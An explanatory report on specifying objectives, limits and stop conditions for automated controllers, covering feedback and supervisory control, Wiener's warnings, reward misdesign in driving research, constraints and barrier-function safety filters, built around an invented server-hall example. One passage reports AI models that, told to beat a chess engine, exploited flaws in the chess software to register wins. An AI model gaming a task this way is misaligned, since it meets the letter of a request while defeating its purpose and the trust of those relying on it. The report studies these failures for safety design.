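# Setting goals, limits and stop conditions for automated controllers

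## What it means to hand control to a machine

An automatic controller is a device or program that reads inputs, chooses actions and carries them out without waiting for a person to approve each one. Examples include thermostats, aircraft autopilots, protective relays on power grids, driverless cars, and AI agents that run commands on a computer. People hand decisions to these systems because they are faster, steadier or cheaper than a human operator. People keep control of the work's purpose only if they can tell the controller what to pursue, what it must not sacrifice along the way, when it must stop and when it must ask, all of which are hard to specify.

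### The feedback loop

The central idea of control engineering is feedback. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the online companion to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on the subject, describes the basic loop as sensing, computation and actuation. In a car's cruise control, the driver chooses a target speed, say 100 km/h, which engineers call the set point. A sensor measures the car's actual speed, which is the controlled variable, meaning the quantity that the loop holds steady. The controller compares the measurement with the set point and computes an action, and an actuator (here the throttle) carries it out. The sensor then measures the new speed, and the cycle repeats. The US standards institute NIST, in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems, describes the same loop in plants and pipelines, where the actuators are valves, breakers, switches and motors.

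The computation can be quite simple. Write e for the error, the target minus the measured value. One of the most common designs, the PID controller, adds up three terms to get its action u:

u = kP · e + kI · (the sum of e over time) + kD · (the rate at which e is changing)

The three k's are fixed numbers that the designer tunes. Suppose the car starts up a long hill where holding 100 km/h takes 10 percentage points more throttle than on the flat, and the first term adds 5 points for each km/h of error. With that term alone, the car settles about 2 km/h too slow, because the term adds throttle only while there is an error. The second term accumulates past error and keeps increasing the throttle until the shortfall is gone. The third responds to how fast the error is changing, so the controller can begin correcting before the error grows large.

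Nobody had to program the hill into the controller. A fixed throttle setting, which engineers call open-loop control, works only if the designer knows the road in advance, while feedback copes with hills and headwinds that nobody predicted. According to FBSwiki, feedback can also make a system unstable if engineers use it badly, and it can let sensor noise affect the system's behaviour.

A controller has no access to the system it controls except through measurements. In a simple loop, a single reading provides all the information the controller uses. In a large plant, sensors measure only some of the relevant quantities, and software computes the rest from a model. Together, these measured and computed values form the state estimate. The controller bases every action on this estimate, even when it is wrong.

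### The slower loop around it

People usually work in a second loop, outside the one the controller runs. According to NIST, operators and engineers in a typical plant watch the process on screens, change set points and algorithms, and adjust the controller's parameters. The encyclopedia entry *Supervisory control* quotes Thomas Sheridan's definition, in which one or more people are "intermittently programming" a computer and continually receiving information from it, while the computer closes the control loop by itself.

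This supervisory loop has the same parts as the inner one. The controlled variable is the controller's behavior, the sensors are displays, alarms and logs, and the target is what the people actually want. The available actions are to stop the controller or give it new instructions. The supervisor also needs an estimate of the system's state. *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction*, a book chapter on operators of automated systems, treats this estimate as central to the job. It describes the operator as having become mainly a monitor, who must work out what state the system is in before deciding whether to intervene.

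NIST gives reasons for wanting both loops. Some processes need a speed and regularity that humans cannot reliably deliver. But NIST calls human oversight essential in most safety-critical operations, and holds that systems as complex as air traffic control need human operators to ensure that each control action serves the larger objective. In one of the guide's examples, which has no automatic controller, a sensor detects high temperatures in a server room and control-centre staff switch on an auxiliary air-conditioning unit. The staff are inside the loop because the unit stays off until they act. If a program switched it on instead, they would move to the outer loop and learn of each decision after the program had carried it out.

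### Steps, plans and goals

Handing control to a machine can mean at least three things: letting it carry out a step, choose the steps, or choose the goal.

*Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy* (2020), by the control engineer Panos Antsaklis, revisits an example from work of the late 1980s that separates choosing a goal from choosing the steps and carrying them out. The pilot of an autonomous spacecraft wants to repair a satellite. The top level of the controller checks whether the repair is possible, selects a robot arm, and produces a sequence: go to the satellite, open the repair hatch, repair. The level below splits "go to the satellite" into legs, with a manoeuvre around an obstacle. At the bottom, stored control algorithms turn each leg into motion, such as ten metres forward and then a turn to the right. The pilot chooses the goal, the upper levels choose the steps, and the bottom level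 carries them out.

The goal is harder to identify when controllers are layered, because each level gives the one below it a target that looks like a goal. NIST notes that engineers sometimes nest control loops, so that one loop supplies the set point of another. In a steel mill, another of Antsaklis's examples, a regulator holds the rollers at a target speed. A higher layer of automation may choose that speed based on the order book, the maintenance schedule and which machines are available, and for that layer the speed is only a step toward its own goal. So if people are to keep control of the goal, they must keep control of the one at the top, which no machine has derived from another goal.

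As people hand over more of the steps to a machine, the goal that remains with them becomes more abstract and harder to write down. With a simple home thermostat, the resident sets a temperature and changes it on leaving the house or going to bed. A smart thermostat picks the temperature itself, using occupancy sensors and a model of comfort. The resident still supplies the goal, which Antsaklis words as thermal comfort with minimum energy use. A temperature is easy to state and to check against a reading, but this goal doesn't specify how much discomfort is acceptable to save a kilowatt-hour.

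A machine can be autonomous without having purposes of its own. The word autonomy comes from the Greek for giving oneself one's own law, but Antsaklis defines it for engineers as the capacity to achieve a set of goals, under a set of uncertainties, without outside intervention. He scores it as L = M_G × M_U, where M_G measures the goals the system can achieve and M_U the uncertainties it can cope with. Treating the intervention the system needs, M_I, as the inverse of M_U gives L = M_G / M_I. In his illustration, every car has the same goal, to drive as a human would under any normal road conditions, and the score rises from 1 for a car with no automation to 100 for full self-driving because the car needs less intervention. He assigns those values by hand, so they rank systems more than they measure them.

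The rest of this report deals with the arrangement in the spacecraft, where the machine chooses and carries out the steps but people still decide the goal.

### A server hall

The following example is invented. No real building or incident lies behind it, and the figures are there to make the arithmetic easy.

A controller runs the cooling in a hall of computer servers. It reads temperature sensors and sets how hard the cooling equipment works. The company that owns the hall has instructed it only to minimise electricity use. Servers normally receive air at up to 27 °C, and air above 32 °C damages them. If cooling fails, the hall warms by 0.5 °C a minute, so air at 27 °C reaches 32 °C in ten minutes. A supervisor can watch the readings on a screen, switch the controller off or change its instructions.

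The company has delegated running the equipment and choosing the settings. It believes it has kept control of the goal, but its instruction does not mention the servers.

### Wiener's argument of 1960

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), explained early on how handing control to a machine goes wrong. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the comfortable belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people have put in, and that people can therefore interfere with its operation at any time.

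Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. It scored each possible move by weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility, then went back over past games and adjusted the weights to fit the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people may eventually understand anything such a machine does. But understanding takes time, and the machine may have finished the task long before. Human criticism then comes too late to be useful, just as a driver may brake only after the car has hit a wall.

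A supervisor also needs to know when there is something to criticise. Wiener compared the lack of this knowledge to locomotor ataxia. A patient with ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he receives no signals about his body's position. Wiener wrote that ataxia can be as great a deprivation as paralysis. Similarly, in the server hall, a supervisor who has an off switch but sees only last night's temperatures may be no better off than one with no switch.

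The essay also considers what people ask for. Wiener observed that many old tales assume magic is literal-minded. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as a consolation payment after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener expected something similar from a machine that learned to fight nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for victory differ from what a country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. The 1960 essay applies the word "literal-minded" only to magic, but Wiener's 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* explicitly applies it to automation, especially machines that learn.

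The war game and the monkey's paw concern goals. They would apply to a machine of any speed, because the fault lies in the request. The late criticism and the car at the wall concern speed, and they would apply even to a machine with a well-chosen goal whenever something else went wrong. The ataxia comparison concerns information. Wiener derives it from speed, since people cannot keep pace with the data the machine works on, but a slow machine with a broken display would leave its supervisor in the same position.

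His best-known example combines all of these. An owner programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. "Maximum productivity" was the wrong goal, because he wanted bottles that he could sell. The factory was not fast for a machine, and six months was ample time to act if anyone had told him about the stock. Bottles accumulated faster than news of them reached him, and this delay turned his error into a ruinous loss.

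Wiener wrote that if we use a machine that we cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, we need to be certain that the purpose we gave it is "the purpose which we really desire". People who quote this often drop the condition. The condition matters because a badly stated goal is survivable while people can still see its effects and step in. The less they can do so, the more exactly they must get the goal right beforehand. In 1964 Wiener explained this in terms of feedback. People normally get what they want by comparing progress with expectation as they go, and in that process the feedback "goes through us". If the feedback is built into a machine that nobody can inspect until the end, catastrophe becomes more likely. He said he would hate to ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking over.

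Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who wrote the checkers program, disagreed sharply with Wiener. "A machine is not a genie," he replied in *Science* in September 1960 (quoted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer specified. In draft comments on another of Wiener's papers, Samuel (1981) still thought the fears were largely unjustified and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings".

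Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to develop wills of their own, and Wiener did write of machines coming to dominate people. But it does not address the bottle factory, where the problem is that a machine with no will follows its owner's stated intention to the letter. The two men agreed more about blame than Samuel acknowledged. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said that if machines ever outdid us, it would be suicide and not assassination. He also warned against confusing what you want with "a formalization of what you want". Any instruction to a controller is such a formalization, so the practical question is how far it departs from what people want and whether they find out in time.

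### Terms

- A *controller* is the automated system that reads inputs, chooses actions and carries them out without approval of each one.
- The *designer* is the person or team that writes the controller's objective and limits before it runs.
- The *supervisor* is the person or team that can stop the controller or change its instructions while it runs.
- *Intent* is what the people who delegate actually want, whether or not they have written it down.
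- The *objective* is the written target, cost function, reward or instruction that the controller pursues.
- A *protected quantity* is something the controller must keep within bounds however much its objective would gain from a breach.
- A *limit* is the value of a protected quantity beyond which people expect harm, such as 32 °C for the air that reaches the servers.
- A *threshold* is the measured value that triggers a protective response, and designers set it short of the limit.
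- A *stop condition* is a rule that says when the controller must cease its task and move to a safe state.
- An *ask condition* is a rule that says when the controller must wait for a person's decision.
- A *safe state* is a condition that the system can hold without further harm while people decide what to do.
- A *proxy metric* is a measurable stand-in for something that people care about and cannot measure directly.
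- A *state estimate* is the controller's computed picture of the world, built from its sensor readings.
- A *spoofed input* is a reading or message that someone has falsified so that the controller acts on a false picture.
- *Loop delay* is the time between a change in the world and the corrective action that answers it.

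## The objective a designer writes down

In the server hall, the company wants undamaged servers and a low electricity bill, but the objective it wrote down is only "minimise electricity use". A controller could meet that objective perfectly by turning the cooling off. Nobody at the company wants this, but they didn't rule it out, because no human operator would have considered it.

Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, split this gap into stages, with the example of a robot that moves a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, including keeping the mug and nearby objects intact. The design specification is the formula the designer gives the robot, which might reward distance from other objects and penalise slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot does. Poor training or a faulty sensor can also keep the robot from doing what the formula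 rewards, so a broken mug doesn't by itself prove that the formula was wrong.

### Four ways to write an objective

The simplest objective is a target value, such as "hold the air at 25 °C". It doesn't specify how much electricity is worth using to correct the last half degree, how quickly to correct a disturbance, or what to do when the equipment cannot reach 25 °C.

A cost or reward function gives every outcome a number, and the controller minimizes the cost or maximizes the reward. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed. To combine several goals into one number, the designer has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for another. The controller takes no account of anything the designer leaves out of the function.

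A formal rule sets out which sequences of events are acceptable. Engineers can write such rules in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, describe a common type, the reach-avoid rule. For the server hall it might be:

(within 10 minutes, the air is at or below 27 °C) and (throughout those 10 minutes, the air stays below 32 °C)

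A formal rule can be precise and still be the wrong one. Another common pattern requires that event Q eventually follows every occurrence of event P, for example that a backup pump starts after an overheating alarm. A pump that starts a week later satisfies this rule unless the engineer adds a deadline. In its basic form, a rule also classes behaviour only as acceptable or unacceptable. It doesn't rank acceptable courses of action, or breaches when the controller cannot avoid one.

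An instruction in ordinary language is the quickest to write and leaves the most to interpretation. Sogokon and colleagues cite a German traffic rule that drivers who pull out to overtake must not endanger anyone behind them. Researchers who wanted to express the rule in logic first had to decide what "endanger" meant. Another team formalised three short passages from the Rules of the Air, some 15,000 words of regulations for pilots.

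AI agents accept instructions in ordinary language, but they still have to fill in what those instructions leave out. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers told AI models to win against a chess engine, a request that people usually assume means winning by legal play. Once models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 inferred that the engine was too strong to beat legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win.

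### Weights are exchange rates

Suppose the company notices the problem and adds overheating to the cooling controller's cost function:

cost = E + w × D

Here E is the electricity used, in kilowatt-hours (kWh), and D is overheating in degree-hours, where one degree-hour means air one degree above 27 °C for one hour. The weight w is the number of kWh that one degree-hour counts as. If w is 3, the designer has accepted a degree-hour of overheating whenever it saves more than 3 kWh.

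Suppose that holding the air at 27 °C takes 100 kWh an hour and that each degree warmer saves 4 kWh. The cost of one hour is then:

| Air temperature | Electricity (kWh) | Cost if w = 3 | Cost if w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 29 °C | 92 | 98 | 102 |
| 33 °C | 76 | 94 | 106 |

Each extra degree saves 4 kWh, so the controller's behaviour changes at a weight of 4. With a weight of 5, it holds the air at 27 °C. With a weight of 3, each extra degree lowers the cost by 1, so the controller keeps warming the hall past 32 °C, where the servers suffer damage. On a day when a degree saves 6 kWh, a weight of 5 is also too low, but a designer who tested the controller only on mild days would not see this.

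The choice of unit matters too. Six hours at 28 °C and one hour at 33 °C both come to six degree-hours, although only the hour at 33 °C damages anything. The designer could square the number of degrees so that large excursions count for more. The hourly objective at d degrees above 27 °C is then 100 − 4d + w × d², which is lowest when d = 2/w. A weight of 1 now gives a compromise of 29 °C. But the formula still allows overheating in exchange for energy savings, and if each degree saved 12 kWh instead of 4, the minimum would be at 33 °C.

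### What a crash was worth

Real designers make such trades too, often without working them out. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) checked the reward functions that researchers had used to train driving software by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. They reviewed 19 papers and studied 10 closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. Then they calculated the total reward for three trips: one that reaches its destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one where the car never leaves its parking place.

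Almost everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it on a drive that is sure to end in a crash. Nine of the ten functions allowed this comparison, and seven of those scored the crash higher than staying parked.

One of the seven functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and took away 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so the penalty for wrecking the car equalled the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. It took away 2 points for moving fully into another lane, which equalled the reward for two metres. On a one-kilometre trip, the successful drive scored 1,003, the crash 501 and the parked car 0. Another function, for a roundabout, took away 10 points for a collision and gave up to 5 points for every tenth of a second of driving, so about a fifth of a second of driving could make up for a crash.

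For the two functions that ranked the crash below staying parked, Knox and colleagues asked how much risk of a crash would make driving and staying parked equally good. One of these functions was for crossing an intersection, where a successful crossing scored 0.8, a crash −10.1 and waiting until time ran out −1. If p is the chance of success, the two choices are equal when:

−1 = 0.8 × p − 10.1 × (1 − p)

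This gives p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. A crossing is about 20 metres long, so the function favours driving even with a collision roughly every 110 metres. The other function, the most cautious of the nine, breaks even at about one collision per kilometre. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

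These figures depend on assumptions about speed and trip length. Knox and colleagues also counted later rewards at full value, although nearly all the papers discounted them in training. One of the seven functions was for a racing game. The CARLA function is still flawed despite these caveats, because a parked car scores zero and a car that travels more than two metres before crashing scores above zero, with or without discounting.

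Low crash penalties can be defended as a training aid, because software that has barely learned to drive crashes constantly, and a heavy penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept this, but they would fix the true penalty first and start training with a smaller one, raising it as the driving improves. In practice, researchers used the same reward both to define good driving and to help the software learn. All eight teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded a particular style of driving, for example by penalising lane changes. That penalty would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

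Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that designers can at least see how much of one goal they are trading for another. Some prices already exist. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, a figure agencies use to weigh small reductions in the risk of death against their cost. It is harder to price a passenger's fright when the car brakes late. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists combining driving goals and resolving conflicts between them among the open problems.

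### Why "maximise" is more demanding than "hold"

A driving reward that increases with every metre has no point at which the car has driven far enough. In *Reinforcement Learning Agent Training with Goals for Real World Tasks*, Zhao and Campos (2021) distinguish open-ended goals like this from goals that can be met, using a language they designed at Microsoft for giving goals to industrial controllers. An engineer picks from five verbs. "Reach" means get into a range as quickly as possible, and "drive" means get there and stay as much as possible. The others are "avoid", "minimise" and "maximise".

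For a "maximise" task, the engineer also sets c, the lowest acceptable value. The software scores a result x as x − c, so the score is zero at c and keeps rising above it. A "reach" task can end once the value is in range, but a "maximise" task continues past c until time runs out, and every further gain earns more reward.

A controller set to keep the server hall between 24 and 27 °C fully meets its objective at 26 °C, but one set to minimise electricity use hasn't met its objective while it can still cut another kilowatt-hour. After the obvious savings, it moves on to ones that nobody has thought about, such as switching off the dehumidifiers. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory would likewise have been safer ordering ten thousand bottles a month than asking for "maximum productivity".

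Even so, the choice of verb does not entirely remove the problem. A controller told to reach 25 °C "as quickly as possible" still has speed to maximise, and may run every compressor at full power.

### What no reward function can express

Even with perfect weights, some tasks cannot be captured by the usual kind of reward function, called a Markov reward. It depends only on the current situation, the action taken and its immediate result, not on what happened earlier. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that a designer who knows which policies are acceptable cannot always find a Markov reward that scores them above all others.

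Suppose, for example, that the server hall has two pumps, A and B, and the company wants one to run by day and the other by night, in either order, so that both get a rest. The acceptable policies are A-then-B and B-then-A. A Markov reward gives separate points for A by day, B by day, A by night and B by night. The combined score of the two acceptable policies is the sum of these four numbers, and so is the combined score of the two unacceptable ones, A-then-A and B-then-B. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both score higher than the unacceptable ones, whatever points the designer chooses.

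Abel and colleagues give a similar example of a robot that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They also drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) points out that this result applies only to rewards defined on the same description of the situation as the policies. If the controller's record of the situation included which pump ran during the day, a designer could easily write a reward for switching. A designer can also keep several scores instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that, for any set of acceptable policies that involve no randomness, some reward with several separate scores can pick out that set. The company could count each pump's shifts separately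 and require at least one from each.

Abel and colleagues also provide an efficient way to find a suitable reward for a given environment, or to establish that none exists. But they show that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them. So if a designer doesn't know which environment the controller will operate in, there may be no reward that is correct for all the possible ones.

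### Reading the objective as evidence

If designers are bound to make mistakes, a controller could treat the written objective as evidence of what they meant. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, compare this to how people understand speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

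Their main assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour, judged by what they truly want, in the environment they had in mind. Let v be the weights that the designer wrote and w a candidate for the weights she meant. The probability of the candidate is then:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

P(w) is how likely the candidate seemed beforehand. φ(v) describes the behaviour that the written weights produce in the designer's environment, as a list of totals such as the distance travelled over grass and over dirt. w·φ(v) is the sum of these totals, each multiplied by its candidate weight, and it measures how good that behaviour would be if the candidate were right. The number β represents how skilled we assume the designer to be. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for everything else the designer could have written, so that a candidate does not become more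 likely just because all behaviour scores highly under it.

In the paper's main example, a designer builds a robot to cross grass and dirt, and it later meets lava. The environment she had in mind contained no lava, so the lava total is zero for every reward she could have written. The weight on lava therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot's probabilities for that weight don't change. The robot can infer from this that the written reward gives it no information about lava. In a simulated test, a robot that took the reward literally drove through the lava, while one that combined this inference with cautious planning went around it. A cooling controller whose designer had tested it only in winter could reason the same way about its first heat wave.

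This method still needs someone to supply the candidate rewards, their starting probabilities and an accurate account of the environment the designer had in mind. Its main assumption is that the written reward performs well in that environment, so the inference goes wrong if the reward performed badly there and nobody noticed. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on the method and keeps the same assumption. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and combines these into one, which helps only if a single reward can serve them all. In 2021, Rudner and Toner judged that existing remedies for bad specifications, including inverse reward design, were hard or costly to apply and offered no guarantees.

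### Can a specification be complete?

Maier and colleagues argue that no written objective can fully capture what people want. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning algorithm needs its objective as an explicit mathematical function.
2. Human preferences are vague, depend on context and leave many unusual cases undecided.
3. So nobody can list them exhaustively, and any function that someone writes will differ from them somewhere.
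4. People and cultures disagree about even widely shared values such as truthfulness, so often there is no single intent to capture.
5. Even one person's choices are rarely consistent enough to fit any function that ranks all outcomes by a single number.

They conclude that misspecification is inevitable. They add that learning the objective from people's judgements doesn't avoid this, because the learned objective is also an approximation.

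The premises are plausible, but they establish only that the objective and the intent differ somewhere, possibly only in situations the controller never encounters. Maier and colleagues reply that the loss could be arbitrarily large and that hard optimisation tends to drive a system toward situations where a measure no longer serves its purpose. The size of the loss depends on the task.

Engineers specify bounded tasks well enough every day. Cruise control holds a set speed, and Sogokon and colleagues cite a driverless airport shuttle whose designers successfully used formal specifications. In 2021, Rudner and Toner observed that most machine-learning systems then in use had narrow tasks, such as detecting card fraud. They argued that in simple applications, people often catch specification errors quickly, and the rest are likely to do limited damage. They expected more serious problems as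 systems took on more complex work.

An airport shuttle runs on its own track and has few actions to choose from. Its designers need a specification that separates good actions from bad ones in the conditions the shuttle will meet, most of which they control. The specification does not have to capture everything that passengers value. Sogokon and colleagues report a proposal to write assumptions about the environment into the specification, which also makes clear when the specification no longer applies.

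The law requires drivers on public roads to take "reasonable care", and what counts as reasonable depends on social norms that change. The company Mobileye turned the phrase into five rules with exact mathematical definitions, such as never hitting anyone from behind. People still disagreed about whether the rules described the right thing. Critics objected that they focus on keeping the car from being to blame for an accident rather than on avoiding accidents altogether.

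So the engineers are right about tasks with few possible actions, a controlled environment and mistakes that people can see and undo, while Maier and colleagues are right about open-ended work among people, especially the case they have in mind, a general-purpose AI system meant to satisfy human preferences. Many controllers fall in between, and giving a controller more to do can move its task from the first kind to the second. A designer could write an adequate objective for a cooling controller that only sets fan speeds within fixed bounds. If the company later lets the same controller move computing jobs between halls, buy electricity and postpone maintenance, that objective will leave out most of what now matters.

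## Quantities the controller must not sacrifice

An incomplete objective can still be safe to pursue if there are limits on what the controller may sacrifice for it. In the server hall, the protected quantity is the temperature of the air reaching the servers, which must not exceed 32 °C.

The cost function E + w × D penalizes overheating, but the penalty protects the servers only while w is greater than the reduction in E from each degree of overheating. Raising w makes overheating rarer, but a large enough reduction in E would still outweigh the penalty.

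A constraint removes every plan that breaches the limit from the controller's options. The controller never compares those plans with the rest, so no saving, however large, can lead it to choose one.

### Limits and their prices

Let R(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average, and C(π) the average total of a separate score that counts harm, such as degree-hours of overheating. The designer sets a budget d for harm. The controller's problem is then:

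maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. One common way to solve it brings back the penalty but lets the calculation find its size:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

λ is a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm finds a policy that makes L large, then raises λ if that policy exceeds the limit and lowers λ if it causes less harm than the limit allows. At the solution, λ is the extra reward the best policy could earn per unit of additional harm allowed. If the limit doesn't reduce the reward the best policy can earn, λ is zero.

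Suppose the company allows no overheating above 27 °C, so d is 0. The multiplier is then the energy that each degree-hour of overheating would save, such as 4 kWh on a mild day and 6 kWh on another. A designer who uses a penalty has to guess this value in advance, even though it changes with the weather. A constraint only requires her to decide how much overheating is acceptable. The company can still use the multiplier to see how much extra energy the limit requires per degree-hour of overheating prevented.

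Even a penalty weight that exactly matches the savings cannot replace the limit here. With a weight of 4 on the mild day, the two cancel, so the objective equals 100 at every temperature and does not distinguish 27 °C from 33 °C.

Because C(π) is an average, this kind of constraint can also permit a rare disaster. A budget of one degree-hour a day allows 99 days with no overheating and then 100 degree-hours in a single day. If one bad hour can ruin the servers, the designer needs a limit that holds at every moment.

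### The cost of leaving something out

Penalties and constraints both require someone to name the quantity first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied what happens when an objective names only some of the things that people value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective that covers only some of them. They assume that:

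- the person always prefers more of each attribute, and the objective always rewards more of each attribute it names;
- the attributes compete for limited resources, so once these are fully used, more of one means less of another;
- each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall;
- the robot keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the highest feasible one.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase a named attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

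An attribute at its floor may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives conditions under which it isn't. The theorem assumes that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u to the person form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Under this assumption, for any u, however low, the robot brings the person's utility below u if the floor of an unnamed attribute is low enough.

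The proof uses the same swap. Because the set is closed and bounded, one of its states has the highest score on the robot's objective. From that state, the robot can still take a little from an unnamed attribute and add it to a named one. The resulting state scores higher than anything in the set, so it must be outside the set, where utility is below u. A robot that pursues the highest feasible score therefore also leaves the set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the assumption is necessary, since without it the result fails for at least one incomplete objective.

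For example, suppose three goods share a budget of 3, and the person's true utility is the sum of their natural logarithms. One unit of each gives a utility of 0, the best possible. The robot's objective adds up the logarithms of only the first two goods:

| Third good | Each named good | Robot's score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.74 | −1.56 |
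| 0.01 | 1.495 | 0.80 | −3.80 |

If the third good has a floor of 0.01, the robot stops at the last row. Moving there from the row above raises its score by only 0.06 and lowers the person's utility by 2.24. A lower floor would make the loss greater.

Early results can be misleading because true utility may rise before it falls. If the world starts with half a unit of each named good and two units of the third, true utility is −0.69. As the robot shifts resources evenly to the named goods, true utility rises to 0 and then falls. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell saw a similar pattern in a model of content recommendation, where the designer valued advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. An objective covering only the first two raised true utility at first, but the gain levelled off and then turned into a loss. Objectives covering any other pair also ended in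 a loss.

Real systems break these assumptions in several ways, many of them helpful. A controller that sets only fan speeds cannot reach most feasible states, so it may never push anything to its floor. An objective to hold a value within a range stops rewarding further gains once the value is in range. Some goods don't compete. For example, sealing a leaky air duct both saves electricity and cools the servers. A floor may also be high enough to limit the damage. In the example, a floor of 0.5 would have limited the loss to 0.25. The theorems also assume that nobody changes the objective, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under further assumptions, people can avoid the loss by updating the objective regularly. The result therefore matters most for a controller with many possible actions and an open-ended objective that nobody reviews.

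### How a safety filter works

Once a designer has named a quantity, a safety filter can enforce its limit at every moment. The filter sits between the controller and the equipment, and changes an action only when needed to keep the quantity within that limit. Keeping the filter separate is useful because it is impractical to redesign a well-tuned controller every time a limit changes, according to Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*.

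Many filters use a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the system is from trouble. Bahati, Bena and Ames (2025), in *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments*, set out the standard method, which has four steps:

1. Choose a function h of the system's state x that is zero or positive when the state is safe and negative when it is not. The states where h is at least zero form the safe set.
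2. Use a model of the system to calculate how fast h would change under each possible action u.
3. Allow only actions under which h falls no faster than γ × h, where γ is a positive number that the designer picks.
4. From the allowed actions, take the one closest to the action k(x) that the controller proposed.

In symbols, the filter solves this problem over and over:

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to (rate of change of h) ≥ −γ × h

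As the system nears the edge of the safe set, h shrinks, and so does the maximum rate at which h may fall. At the edge, that rate is zero, so the system cannot leave the set.

In the server hall, let T be the air temperature and h = 32 − T. Without cooling, the hall warms by 0.5 °C a minute, and a cooling action u reduces this by u. With γ = 0.1 per minute, the condition in step 3 becomes:

0.5 − u ≤ 0.1 × (32 − T), which means u ≥ 0.1 × (T − 27)

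At 27 °C, the filter allows the controller to turn the cooling off. At 30 °C, it requires cooling of at least 0.3 °C a minute, so it passes on a proposed 0.4 unchanged but raises a proposed 0 to 0.3. At 32 °C, the minimum is 0.5, which cancels the warming.

Suppose the air is at 27 °C and the controller proposes no cooling from then on. Without the filter, the air would reach 32 °C in ten minutes. With the filter, it would be at about 30.2 °C after ten minutes and would then approach 32 °C without reaching it. The filter doesn't correct the objective, so a controller set only to minimise electricity use will keep the hall just under the limit for as long as it runs.

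The choice of γ determines how early the filter intervenes. Wabersich and colleagues use a version that advances in time steps and requires the next value of h to be at least (1 − s) times the current one. With s = 1, the filter acts only to prevent a breach, while a smaller s makes it act earlier and more gently. They ran such a filter on an electric motor drive that needs a new action every 150 microseconds, and the slowest calculation took about 28 microseconds.

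Engineers have also used barrier functions on larger machines. Bahati and colleagues computed safe sets from a robot's own map of its surroundings, fast enough for four-legged and humanoid robots to avoid moving obstacles. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports on barrier functions in the VISTA F-16 jet.

### What the guarantee depends on

The filter's promise is a mathematical one, so it holds only if the mathematics describes the real equipment.

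The filter works only if its model of the hall is right. Suppose the hall warms by 0.7 °C a minute because the company has added servers since the designer measured it. The filter still requires cooling of only 0.1 × (T − 27), which doesn't balance the warming until the air reaches 34 °C. Adding 0.2 to the minimum cooling would allow for this error and keep the hall from passing 32 °C. Wabersich and colleagues build in a similar allowance, and their guarantee covers disturbances only up to the size they assumed. The filter would also fail if the temperature reading were false.

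The safe set must also contain only states from which some available action keeps the system inside the set. A car one metre from a wall hasn't hit it yet, but at 100 km/h no brakes can prevent the crash, so the car's safe set has to depend on speed as well as distance.

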